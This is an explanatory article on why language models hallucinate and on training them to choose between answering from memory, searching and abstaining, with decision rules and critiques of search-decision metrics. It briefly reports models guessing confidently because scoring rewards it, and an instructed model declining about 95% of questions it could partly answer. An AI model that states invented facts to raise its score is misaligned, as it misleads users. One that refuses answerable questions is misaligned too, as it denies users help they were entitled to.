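# Training language models to search when they do not know the answer

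## Why language models guess, and what a search tool changes

A large language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, its developers train it on a very large body of documents, adjusting billions of internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In post-training, they then turn this predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The assistant's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone, without documents or tools.

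A language model's parametric knowledge stops at the date of its last training document and is thin on facts that few documents mention. When a question falls into one of these gaps, the model often gives a specific, fluent and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. With a search tool, the model can instead query a search engine and answer from the results. Training can make this a habit, but it is harder to train a model to search only where its own knowledge fails and answer directly elsewhere. The difficulty begins with the reasons models guess.

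### How a model comes to state a fact it lacks

A model writes an answer one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this loop looks up a fact and could find it missing. After the words "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is the likely continuation whether or not any training document contained the right one, so the model produces a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

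One might blame errors in the training documents. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should still produce falsehoods if every document were true. Their argument turns the model into a judge of statements. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and split them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Now show this judge a half-and-half mixture of true training statements and randomly chosen errors. It will misclassify some share of them, and the model's own rate of false output obeys

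error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and pretraining tends to shrink δ, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training data. So where true and false statements look alike, as they do with birthdays, the judge does badly and the model must err. Models rarely misspell, by contrast, because spelling follows patterns. For arbitrary facts, a related result is that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, say in an obituary, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

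Neither result makes hallucination inevitable. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be a poor predictor of text, with a large δ. One-off facts also don't account for every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although the web tends to repeat real ones many times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

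Language models often contain some internal signal that they can't answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten small models (3 to 14 billion weights) just before the first word of a reply. They compared the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer with that of the likeliest token that would begin an admission such as "I don't know". The difference between the scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every model and on every test. Yet the answer token still scored higher on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models). Earlier layers of the network shifted the scores towards answering, and later layers shifted them back, often too weakly to reverse the preference. The finding suggests that training has a signal to work with, but it bears only indirectly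 on facts that a model never learned, because the unanswerable questions either had no settled answer or came with passages that lacked the needed information.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training has reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of what remains to the way people score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so abstaining (declining to answer) scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining however small p is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over thousands of questions, such guesses raise a model's score. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for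 "I don't know" and the tenth gives only a little.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how scoring by accuracy alone can mislead. OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

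Kalai and colleagues propose penalties of this kind, stated in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses t/(1−t) points, a guess with probability p of being correct scores p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1 point, and only above 90% when it is 9 points.

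The arithmetic is indisputable, but whether it explains how real models behave is less certain, because a test does not itself train a model. Developers do use test scores to help choose data, methods and finished models, so the scores influence models indirectly. Scores also shape models through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model makes its own attempts and those that score well become more likely. If the score is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, the same arithmetic applies directly to training.

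In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard in which the model writes two answers, compares them, and abstains if they disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, in Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected it. When one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.43 to 0.52.

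### Answering, abstaining or searching

Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). All three answered from memory without searching the web, and all three got the title wrong. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", with the right university but the wrong year. DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and named the wrong university, Harvard and MIT respectively.

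If a chatbot had abstained, it would have avoided saying anything false, but it wouldn't have helped the user. Abstaining is the best a model can do when it lacks the fact and has no tools. On a test that marks answers only as right or wrong, abstaining scores zero, the same as the invented titles.

A model with a search tool could instead make a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises. It might write an opening marker, the query "Adam Kalai PhD dissertation title", and a closing marker. The software pauses the model, runs the query, and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The model then resumes writing, and if the results include a library record of the thesis, the correct title is now the likely continuation. In *Search-R1* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, the model writes these markers while reasoning and can search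 several times before it answers.

A model's search decision is its choice, for a given question, between answering from memory and searching. Searching does not remove the need to abstain, because the results may be irrelevant and some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, are not online. The model must then guess or abstain, and Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still favours guessing.

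Instructing a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer is unreliable. In *Navigating Uncertainty*, Erbacher, Guigue and colleagues (2024) told Mistral-7B-instruct, a small open model, to answer only if it knew and otherwise to say "I don't know". On Natural Questions, a collection of real web queries, it declined about 95% of the time and answered 2.4% of the questions correctly. The base version, given 16 worked examples in its prompt, answered 29% correctly, so the instruction probably kept the model from answering many questions it could have got right. DeepSeek-V3, given a similar instruction, still produced three wrong birthdays.

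### From retrieving every time to choosing

The older way to connect a language model to documents does not let the model decide whether to search. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) paired a model with an index of Wikipedia and a retriever, a component that finds passages relevant to the input. The model uses those passages to write its answer. This makes answers more factual, but the system retrieves passages for a question about the capital of France just as it does for one about an obscure thesis. It spends computation on retrieval every time, whether or not the passages help.

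In another line of work, models wrote their own queries. Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021), in *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, trained one network to turn a conversation into a search query and another to write a reply using the results. BlenderBot 2, a chatbot from Facebook's research laboratory, used their method to search the internet.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, illustrates the two main kinds of training, imitation and reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. The commands were new to GPT-3, so the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model further to reproduce the commands people had issued. Because imitation alone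 is unlikely to carry a model far beyond the people it copies, they also gathered about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers. They trained a separate model to predict people's preferences and used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the purely imitative model 58% of the time. Sampling 64 answers from the imitative model and keeping the one the preference model scored highest did better, at 68%. WebGPT had no option to answer from memory, since it composed an answer only after quoting at least one reference.

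LaMDA, a dialogue model from Google, can search before it replies (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). It first drafts a reply from memory, for instance that the tennis player Rafael Nadal is 31. It then generates a second piece of text, and the first word determines where the rest goes. "TS" sends it to a set of tools that includes a search system, and "User" sends it to the person. In the example, the query returns an age of 35 and the model corrects its draft. The training examples came from crowdworkers, who decided which claims to look up by judging whether they went beyond common sense. Nobody checked whether LaMDA would have got those claims right unaided.

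In *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the model decides whether to search in a separate step, where it reads the last turn of the conversation and outputs either "do search" or "do not search". For training, the team labelled every question from three standard question-answering collections "do search". They labelled other turns by whether a human had used retrieved knowledge in replying, or by whether the text mentioned a named entity. A factual question therefore always counted as a reason to search, even if the model could have answered it correctly without searching.

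*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to tying searches to what the model did not know. It trained GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, only on tool calls whose results made the following text easier for GPT-J to predict. A call would tend to fail this filter if GPT-J could already predict its result well.

The finished model nonetheless searched almost every time. Erbacher and colleagues report that it called "the web API" for 99.3% of questions, without really distinguishing those it could answer from those it could not. The figure is correct, but the API was a search engine over a stored copy of Wikipedia, and the questions came from three question-answering sets. For these tests, Schick and colleagues had switched off a separate question-answering tool. They had also let a call begin whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, whereas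 normally it had to be the most likely.

Under the normal rule, Toolformer made calls on only 8.5% of the questions in one of those sets, WebQuestions. It was also somewhat selective, calling tools more often on items it was likely to get wrong without them. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, it used tools for 40% of the items under the normal rule. It got 44% of the rest right without help, compared with 35% of all items when tools were off. The gap on WebQuestions was much smaller, 19.9% against 18.9%. Under the looser rule this selectivity disappeared, but accuracy on WebQuestions rose from 19.3% to 26.3%. Neither the training nor the scoring penalized calls, so searching nearly always was the better policy. Schick and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it ignores the computation a call requires.

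Erbacher and colleagues set out to train a model that answers directly when it can and searches only when its answer would be wrong. They note that the questions a model can answer depend on its size and training, so a fixed dataset cannot record when each model needs to search. Earlier labelling schemes had avoided this problem.

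## When a search is the right choice, and how to score the decision

The decision to search should depend on how likely the model's answer from memory is to be right, how likely the search is to fail, and the resources the search uses. A short probability calculation can include all three. The goal of searching only when the model would otherwise be wrong leaves out the last two and treats every answer from memory as either certainly right or certainly wrong.

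### The decision rule

For a single question, let p be the chance that the model answers correctly from memory, and s the chance that it answers correctly after searching. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, a wrong answer loses w points and a search costs c points. On average, the model's three options are worth:

- answering from memory: p − (1 − p)w, which equals p(1 + w) − w
- searching, then answering: s(1 + w) − w − c
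- abstaining: 0

Searching beats answering from memory when the second value exceeds the first. The −w cancels, and dividing by 1 + w leaves

p < s − c/(1 + w)

Searching beats abstaining when the second value is above zero, which means

s > (w + c)/(1 + w)

The model should search only if both conditions hold. If either fails, it should answer from memory when p is above w/(1 + w), the confidence threshold from Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal, and abstain when p is below it.

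Suppose s = 0.85, c = 0.2 and w = 1. The model should then search when p is below 0.85 − 0.2/2 = 0.75. Searching is worth 0.5 points, so it also beats abstaining. If wrong answers carry no penalty (w = 0), the threshold drops to 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time is therefore worth a search when w = 1 but not when w = 0. Raising w moves the threshold closer to s but never past it, so a model that is at least as reliable from memory as it is after searching should not search, however large the penalty for errors.

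A very large penalty for errors can also rule out searching. With w = 9, searching beats abstaining only if s is above 0.92, so at s = 0.85 the model should abstain unless p is above 0.9. This assumes that the model always answers after a search. Suppose instead that it can recognise poor results and abstain, and that out of 100 searches it answers correctly 85 times, abstains 10 times and errs 5 times. A search is then worth 0.85 − 0.05 × 9 − 0.2 = 0.2 points, so searching is again better than abstaining.

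Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2026) prove a similar rule in *MASH* for a training reward that is zero for a wrong answer and, for a correct answer, decreases as the model searches more. Under this reward, the best policy answers from memory when its expected accuracy without searching is higher than the highest expected reward it could get by searching.

The rule does not supply values for c and w. A search costs money (a typical price is $5 per 1,000 queries) and takes time. In one system from *ConfRAG* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the median response took 480 milliseconds from memory and 1,900 with retrieval. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no universal threshold exists. Casual chat favours quick answers, medical diagnosis can justify long searches, and legal research requires exhaustive ones. The same model should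 therefore use different thresholds for searching in different products.

### A needed search may not help

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes need from utility. A model needs a tool if it does poorly without one, so need depends only on p. The tool's utility is the model's score with it minus its score without it. This corresponds to s − p, the difference that the decision rule weighs against the cost. Utility is harder to predict because it also depends on what the search engine will return.

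Wu and colleagues had models describe 500 entities drawn from real chat logs, once without web search and once with it, and sorted the factuality scores into low, middle and high bands. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored low or middle on 350 entities without search. With search, 154 moved up a band, 188 stayed where they were and 8 moved down, so more than half of the needed searches brought no visible improvement. Of the 150 entities that scored high without search, 48 moved down. A score in the top band can only stay or fall, so random variation probably accounts for part of that loss.

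In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss when models had access to tools for school mathematics. They called a problem simple if a model solved it in at least half of eight unaided attempts. On simple problems, access to tools lowered average accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group of models. They seem to have used the same eight attempts both to select the simple problems and to measure baseline accuracy, which would inflate the baseline and exaggerate the loss. Still, both studies suggest that s can be lower than p, in which case searching would be a mistake even if searches carried no penalty.

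Better decisions about when to search could considerably improve even a strong model's score. On the 500 entities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched. When it decided for itself, it searched 32% of the time and scored 0.85. Taking the better of the two results for each entity would have given a score of 0.94, with searches for 39% of them. This is an upper bound, because no model can see both results before deciding.

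### Four outcomes

To score search decisions, researchers usually say that a question needs a search if the model gets it wrong from memory. The model is then right to search when it does not know the answer and to answer from memory when it does. Over-searching means searching for something the model already knows, or continuing to search after it has found enough. Under-searching means answering from memory when the model does not know the answer. These labels ignore whether a search would find the answer, so a question whose answer is nowhere online counts as needing a search, although the best response is to abstain.

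An invented example makes the scores easier to compare. Take 100 questions and a model that answers 40 of them correctly from memory and the other 60 incorrectly. After a search it answers 85% correctly in both groups, so search results mislead it on 6 of the 40 it knew. Three versions of this model differ only in when they search:

| | Always searches | Never searches | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
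| Knew it, answered from memory | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Knew it, searched (over-searching) | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Did not know it, answered from memory (under-searching) | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Did not know it, searched | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Correct answers | 85 | 40 | 81 |

A version that chose perfectly would answer 40 questions from memory, search for 60 and get 91 right.

### Search-decision F1

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, treat the decision as a classification task with "search not needed" as the positive class. Precision is the share of the model's answers from memory that are correct. Recall is the share of the questions it knows that it answers from memory. Search-decision F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

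F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The choosing version answers 40 questions from memory and gets 30 right. It knew the answers to 40 questions in total, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 75%. The version that always searches gives no answers from memory, so its recall and F1 are both zero, even though it has the most correct answers. The F1 formula has no term for its 60 needed searches. The version that never searches has a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%.

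Lin and colleagues made the same comparison with two real models trained from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One used *Search-R1*'s method and searched for every question, while the other learned to answer without a search tool. Averaged over seven question sets, the first answered 39.4% of questions correctly and the second 27.6%. The first model needed 72.4% of its searches, and its F1 was 0.

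For the model without search, Lin and colleagues report an F1 of 27.6, which does not follow from their own counts. It answered every question from memory, 27.6% correctly and 72.4% incorrectly, so its precision is 27.6% and its recall 100%. That gives

F1 = 2 × 0.276 × 1 / (0.276 + 1) = 0.433

or 43.3 on their scale. The printed figure is simply the model's accuracy. Averaging over question sets cannot explain the discrepancy. For a model that never searches and has accuracy a, F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), which is larger than a for any accuracy between 0 and 1.

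The main results, for two smaller models, contain the same slip. Calculating F1 for each question set and then averaging the scores raises the result for the version trained without search from 23.1 to 36.2 for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 29.6 to 44.0 for Llama-3.2-3B. AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues' method for training a model to choose whether to search, still scores higher, at 54.0 and 60.6, but by a smaller margin.

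Always searching scores zero because "search not needed" is the positive class. If "search needed" were the positive class, the 7-billion-weight model that always searches would score 84.0 and the one that never searches would score 0. Lin and colleagues chose their version to measure whether a model avoids unnecessary searches. They also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of known questions answered from memory and the share of unknown questions searched. A model that always searches scores 50% on this measure, as does one that never searches. AdaSearch scores 76.3% with Qwen2.5-3B.

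F1 also penalizes an unnecessary search and a wrong answer from memory equally, whatever c and w are. Lin and colleagues trained AdaSearch with several thresholds for the solve rate, the share of sampled answers that are correct without search, which they used to estimate p. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased searches from 1.08 to 1.21 per question and accuracy from 36.0% to 36.8%, but lowered F1 from 54.0 to 46.2. A developer who pays little per search might still prefer the higher threshold.

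The labels depend on what each model knows, so Lin and colleagues advise comparing F1 only between models trained from the same base. Of two models that never search, the one that knows more facts gets a higher F1, even though its decisions about when to search are no better.

### Trigger precision and recall

Huang and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B to say it is unsure when it would otherwise answer wrongly. Their system then uses retrieved documents for those questions. They treat "search needed" as the positive class, so trigger precision is the share of the model's searches that were needed, and trigger recall is the share of needed searches that it made. In the invented example, always searching gives 60% precision and 100% recall, while the version that chooses when to search scores 83% on both.

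These are sensible definitions, but Huang and colleagues estimate them from overall percentages instead of checking each question. On questions built from DBpedia, a database of facts, the original model gave no answer to 22.0% and a wrong answer to 26.0%, so 48.0% needed a search. The trained model was unsure about 63.3% and wrong about 5.2%. The estimate takes the smaller of 63.3 and 48.0 as the number of needed searches made, and counts the 5.2 as missed:

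precision = 48.0 / 63.3 = 75.8%

recall = 48.0 / (48.0 + 5.2) = 90.2%

The needed searches that the model made and those it missed add up to 53.2, but only 48.0 were needed. If all the wrong answers were on questions that needed a search, the model made at most 42.8 of the needed searches, so precision is at most 67.6% and recall at most 89.2%.

The estimate assumes that the questions that triggered a search overlap as much as possible with those that needed one. Any model that searches less often than necessary therefore gets a precision of 100%, even if it picks the questions at random. The original Llama, told to answer only if confident, was unsure about 26.8% of the DBpedia questions, so its estimated precision was 100%. Triggering searches at random would actually give a precision of about 48%. In the invented example, the same method would give the choosing version a precision of 100%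 instead of 83%.

### Counting searches and their cost

The simplest measure of efficiency is the average number of searches per question. It counts both necessary and unnecessary searches, so a model can lower its average by dropping either kind. Lin and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-3B with a small, fixed penalty for every search. This version averaged 0.77 searches per question and answered 33.2% of questions correctly, while AdaSearch averaged 1.08 searches and answered 36.0% correctly. Only 36.1% of the penalized model's answers from memory were right, compared with 45.1% for AdaSearch, which suggests that some of the searches it skipped were necessary.

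*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a more extreme case. When researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before acting, it described the tool calls it would make without writing valid ones. Its calls fell almost to zero, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

Xie and colleagues found a way to separate necessary searches from unnecessary ones. They took responses with correct final answers, removed the searches one at a time, starting with the last, and made the model answer with what remained. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. The method needs several extra runs per question and leaves out questions the model got wrong.

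Tool productivity combines accuracy with the number of searches. A correct answer after m searches earns 1/(1 + m), a wrong answer earns nothing, and the score is the average over all questions. The first search halves the value of a correct answer. With s = 0.85, a model maximises its score by searching only when p is below 0.425. This is the same threshold as when w is 0 and a search deducts 0.425 points.

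This large implicit penalty on searching can rank a less accurate model higher. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, Gul and colleagues compared a model that never searched with a *Search-R1* model that searched three times per question. The model that never searched answered 26.5% correctly and the *Search-R1* model 56.3%, but the model that never searched had the higher tool productivity, 26.5 compared with 14.1.

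Xie and colleagues instead measure Tokens Per Correctness, the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones. A lower score is better, and abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct. The cost of one response is

cost = g + 0.25x + 500n

where g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number it reads (including search results), and n is the number of searches. The weights are meant to reflect market prices, but the weight of 500 does not match the prices that Xie and colleagues cite. At $5 per 1,000 searches, one search costs half a cent. At $0.60 per million generated tokens, half a cent buys about 8,300 tokens. Their formula therefore counts each search at about a seventeenth of its stated price.

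Tokens Per Correctness also adds no penalty for a wrong answer beyond the tokens it uses, so an inaccurate model that uses few tokens can get the best score. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 57.5% of the answerable questions correctly without search, at 176 tokens per correct response. With search, it answered 71.7% correctly, at 828 tokens per correct response.

The table below shows all these measures for the three invented versions, with c = 0.2 for the points. The Tokens Per Correctness figures are based on an assumed 100 generated tokens per response and 1,000 tokens of returned text per search.

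| | Always searches | Never searches | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, w = 0 | 65 | 40 | 69 |
| Points, w = 1 | 50 | −20 | 50 |
| Points, w = 3 | 20 | −140 | 12 |
| Search-decision F1 | 0% | 57% | 75% |
| Trigger precision | 60% | undefined | 83% |
| Trigger recall | 100% | 0% | 83% |
| Searches per question | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Tool productivity | 42.5 | 40 | 55.5 |
| Tokens Per Correctness (lower is better) | 1,000 | 250 | 679 |

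Compared with always searching, the choosing version makes 40 fewer searches, which saves 8 points, but gets 4 more questions wrong. Each extra error loses the 1 point a correct answer would have earned, plus a penalty of w points, so the two versions score the same when w = 1. Choosing scores higher when the penalty is smaller. When it is larger, always searching scores higher, even though its search-decision F1 is still zero.

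## Finding out what the model already knows

To train a model to search only when necessary, developers first need to estimate p in the decision rule, the chance that the model will answer correctly from memory, for each training question. Researchers can't read p from the model's weights, so they switch search off, ask the model questions whose answers they have, and count how often it is right. They then use the results to label each question as one to answer from memory or one to search for.

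### Why every model needs its own labels

Erbacher and colleagues point out that no fixed dataset can record which questions need a search, because this varies from model to model. They tested two sizes of T5, an older language model from Google, on a collection of quiz questions called TriviaQA. The version with 770 million weights answered 19.4% correctly, and the version with 11 billion answered 51.9%. At least 32.5% of the questions therefore need the label "search" for the small model and "answer from memory" for the large one. Lin and colleagues accordingly build a separate training set for each model.

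The label also depends on the prompt. When Lin and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B to answer immediately, it got an average of 11.4% right across seven question sets. When they let it reason first, it got 19.1% right, although part of the gain may come from tidier formatting, since their grader required an exact match. Instructions to be careful lower accuracy. When Huang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to answer only if it was confident, its share of correct answers on DBpedia questions fell from 52.0% to 47.0%. Some questions are then labeled "unknown" even though the model would have answered them correctly without the warning. It is safest to label with the prompt the finished model will use, as Huang and colleagues do.

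### From questions to labels

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model each question several times, with search switched off.
3. Grade each answer against the known one.
4. Divide the number of correct answers by the number sampled to get the solve rate.
5. Compare the solve rate with a threshold. A question at or above the threshold gets the label "answer", and a question below it gets "search".

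The model should not have already trained on the questions with their answers, because it may have memorised the answers. Erbacher and colleagues fine-tuned T5 for question answering on one part of each dataset and took their labels from another part.

Here is an invented example with five questions and ten sampled answers to each:

| Question | Correct answers out of 10 | Label at threshold 0.5 | Label at threshold 0.1 |
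|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 10 | answer | answer |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | 7 | answer | answer |
| Year the Suez Canal opened | 4 | search | answer |
| Director of an obscure 1950s film | 1 | search | answer |
| Title of a little-read doctoral thesis | 0 | search | search |

The higher threshold sends three questions to the search engine, and the lower one sends only the question about the thesis. If the model follows its labels and its solve rates stay the same, it will average 0.3 wrong answers from memory under the higher threshold and 1.8 under the lower one.

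Both thresholds are in use. Lin and colleagues sample ten answers per question to build their training set, and use a threshold of 0.5. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, the earlier version of *MASH*, also sample ten answers but use 0.1. They need these labels only for the methods they compare with their own, which learns from a penalty for each search and needs no labels. They took 0.1 from previous work and note that researchers have not agreed on how to choose the threshold.

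The decision rule from the previous section gives a way to judge these numbers. If a search leads to a correct answer 85% of the time and wrong answers carry no penalty, a threshold of 0.5 is right when the penalty for searching is 0.35 points. A threshold of 0.1 is right only when that penalty is 0.75 points, three quarters of the value of a correct answer, and few products justify a penalty that large.

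The lower value makes more sense for the methods Gul and colleagues were testing, which train a model to abstain. When a model can only guess or abstain, the threshold is w/(1 + w), so a threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a penalty w of one ninth of a point. *TIAR* (2026), which also trains models to abstain, starts from a common scoring scheme that deducts a full point for each error, giving a threshold of 0.5.

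*TIAR* also estimates the model's ability differently, by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts in which the model did not abstain. Suppose a model answers correctly three times, answers wrongly once, and abstains six times. Its score on this measure is 0.75, but its solve rate is 0.3. The solve rate is the better guide for deciding when to search, because a user who gets "I don't know" six times out of ten would benefit from a search.

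To test whether models abstain on the right questions, Gul and colleagues use only questions that the base model always gets right or always gets wrong. These have the same label at any threshold, so there is no need to choose one. The test is fair to every method, but it omits the questions in between, where the decision is hardest.

### One answer or several

Some researchers take a single answer to each question instead of measuring a solve rate. Huang and colleagues ask Llama-3.1-70B each question once and label the question by whether the answer is right. Erbacher and colleagues also take one answer, generated greedily, meaning the software always picks the most likely next token. A greedy answer is the same every time, so repeating the question would add nothing.

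Greedy and sampled answers can lead to different labels. Suppose a model gives the right date in 30% of its samples and spreads the other 70% over dozens of wrong dates. The right date is the most common answer, so greedy generation will usually produce it, and the question will be labeled "answer". With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5 for the share that are correct, the label will usually be "search". Either label can be correct, because the model's reliability depends on whether the finished product samples its answers or generates them greedily.

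For a model that samples, one answer is a noisy measurement, and so are ten. Take a question with a true solve rate of 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5 it should get the label "search", but it gets "answer" if five or more of the ten samples happen to be correct. The chance of that is

P(5 or more correct) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(10−k), for k from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.150

so ten samples mislabel the question 15% of the time. A single sample would mislabel it 30% of the time, and twenty samples about 5%. At a threshold of 0.1 the right label is "answer", and the procedure goes wrong only if all ten samples are incorrect, which has a probability of 0.7^10, or 2.8%.

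Wrong labels become more likely as the true solve rate approaches the threshold. With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5, a question with a true rate of 0.45 gets the wrong label about half the time. These mistakes do little harm if the threshold reflects the real trade-off between searching and answering, because the two options are then almost equally good near the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 is more of a problem because one lucky guess in ten is enough for the label "answer". A question that the model gets right only 5% of the time will get that label 40% of the time.

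On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses can appear to know the answer under either threshold. A model that answers at random has a true solve rate of 0.5, so ten samples will reach the 0.5 threshold 62% of the time. If most of the answers in a dataset are "no", a model can do better by always saying "no". Gul and colleagues found this imbalance among the comparison questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, and left the comparison questions out.

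Extra samples may still matter less in practice than the binomial formula suggests. Lin and colleagues found that basing their search labels on more samples improved the trained model, but using a single sample per question lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points and search-decision F1 by 1.9 points compared with their main experiment. They suggest that reinforcement learning had already concentrated the model's probability on fewer answers. If most questions have a solve rate near 0 or 1, one sample usually gives the same label as ten.

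### Llama 3's knowledge probe

All these methods need a supply of questions with reliable answers. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a way to produce them from the model's own pre-training documents. The procedure, which Meta calls a knowledge probe, has six steps:

1. Extract a snippet of text from the pre-training data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the snippet.
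3. Sample several responses to the question from Llama 3.
4. Use Llama 3 as a judge to score whether each response is correct, with the snippet as the reference.
5. Use Llama 3 again to score whether each response is informative.
6. If the responses are consistently informative and incorrect, have Llama 3 write a refusal to serve as the training response.

The fifth step separates specific false answers from vague or evasive ones. Only the false answers need correcting, since a model that already declines a question gives no false information. Because of the word "consistently" in the sixth step, a question that Llama 3 sometimes gets right does not lead to a refusal. This makes the rule lenient, so the probe is closer to a threshold of 0.1 than 0.5.

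The probe needs no human-written questions, and it can cover any subject in the training data. Because the model processed every snippet during pre-training, a wrong answer shows that it failed to retain or recall a fact it was trained on, which a quiz collection can't show. But the snippet may be wrong. Meta acknowledges that its pre-training data is not always correct or consistent, and it collected a small set of labelled examples for sensitive topics where false statements are common.

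Meta used the probe to train Llama 3 to refuse, not to search. It built its examples of search calls separately, from prompts designed to require a tool, such as questions about events after the model's training data ends. To discourage needless calls, it added easy questions from existing datasets, with answers that used no tools. This second procedure does not test what Llama 3 knows. A developer could combine the two procedures by replacing the refusal in the sixth step with a search call.

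### When the grader is wrong

More samples reduce chance errors, but they don't help if the grader misjudges the same answer every time. Erbacher and colleagues use exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list. They give the example of a model that answers "Napoleon I" when the list contains only "Napoleon". The answer is marked wrong, so the question gets the label "search" even though the model knew the answer.

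To reduce such errors, they convert text to lower case and remove punctuation and stopwords (very common words such as "the"). This fixes the error for "Napoleon I" only if the stopword list includes the pronoun "I", and it doesn't fix it for "Napoleon Bonaparte".

Lin and colleagues use a looser test for their labels, which accepts any answer that contains a correct one. If the list of correct answers contains "Napoleon", the test accepts "Napoleon I" and "Napoleon Bonaparte", but also "Napoleon III", who was a different emperor. It still rejects "Napoleon" if the list contains only "Napoleon I".

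A language model can grade answers by meaning instead. Huang and colleagues use Llama-3.1-405B, which is larger than the model they are testing, and include worked examples in its instructions. In the examples for a book by William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, "W Shakespeare" is correct and "Roma Shakespeare", which merges the two names, is wrong. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models grade such answers with 99% accuracy. This method requires an extra model call for every answer, or ten extra calls per question when there are ten samples.

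If the grader rejects correct answers, the model learns to waste searches on things it already knows, whereas if the grader accepts wrong answers, the model learns to state falsehoods from memory. A strict grader is safer when wrong answers are heavily penalized, even if it mislabels more answers overall.

### Agreement and stated confidence

For questions that have no answer key, developers might look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output, such as disagreement among its answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues asked models each question 20 times and used the most frequent answer's share of the 20 as a measure of confidence. They grouped answers by meaning, so differences in wording did not count as disagreement. On CRAG, a set of questions about subjects such as finance, sport and film, this share largely matched the models' accuracy.

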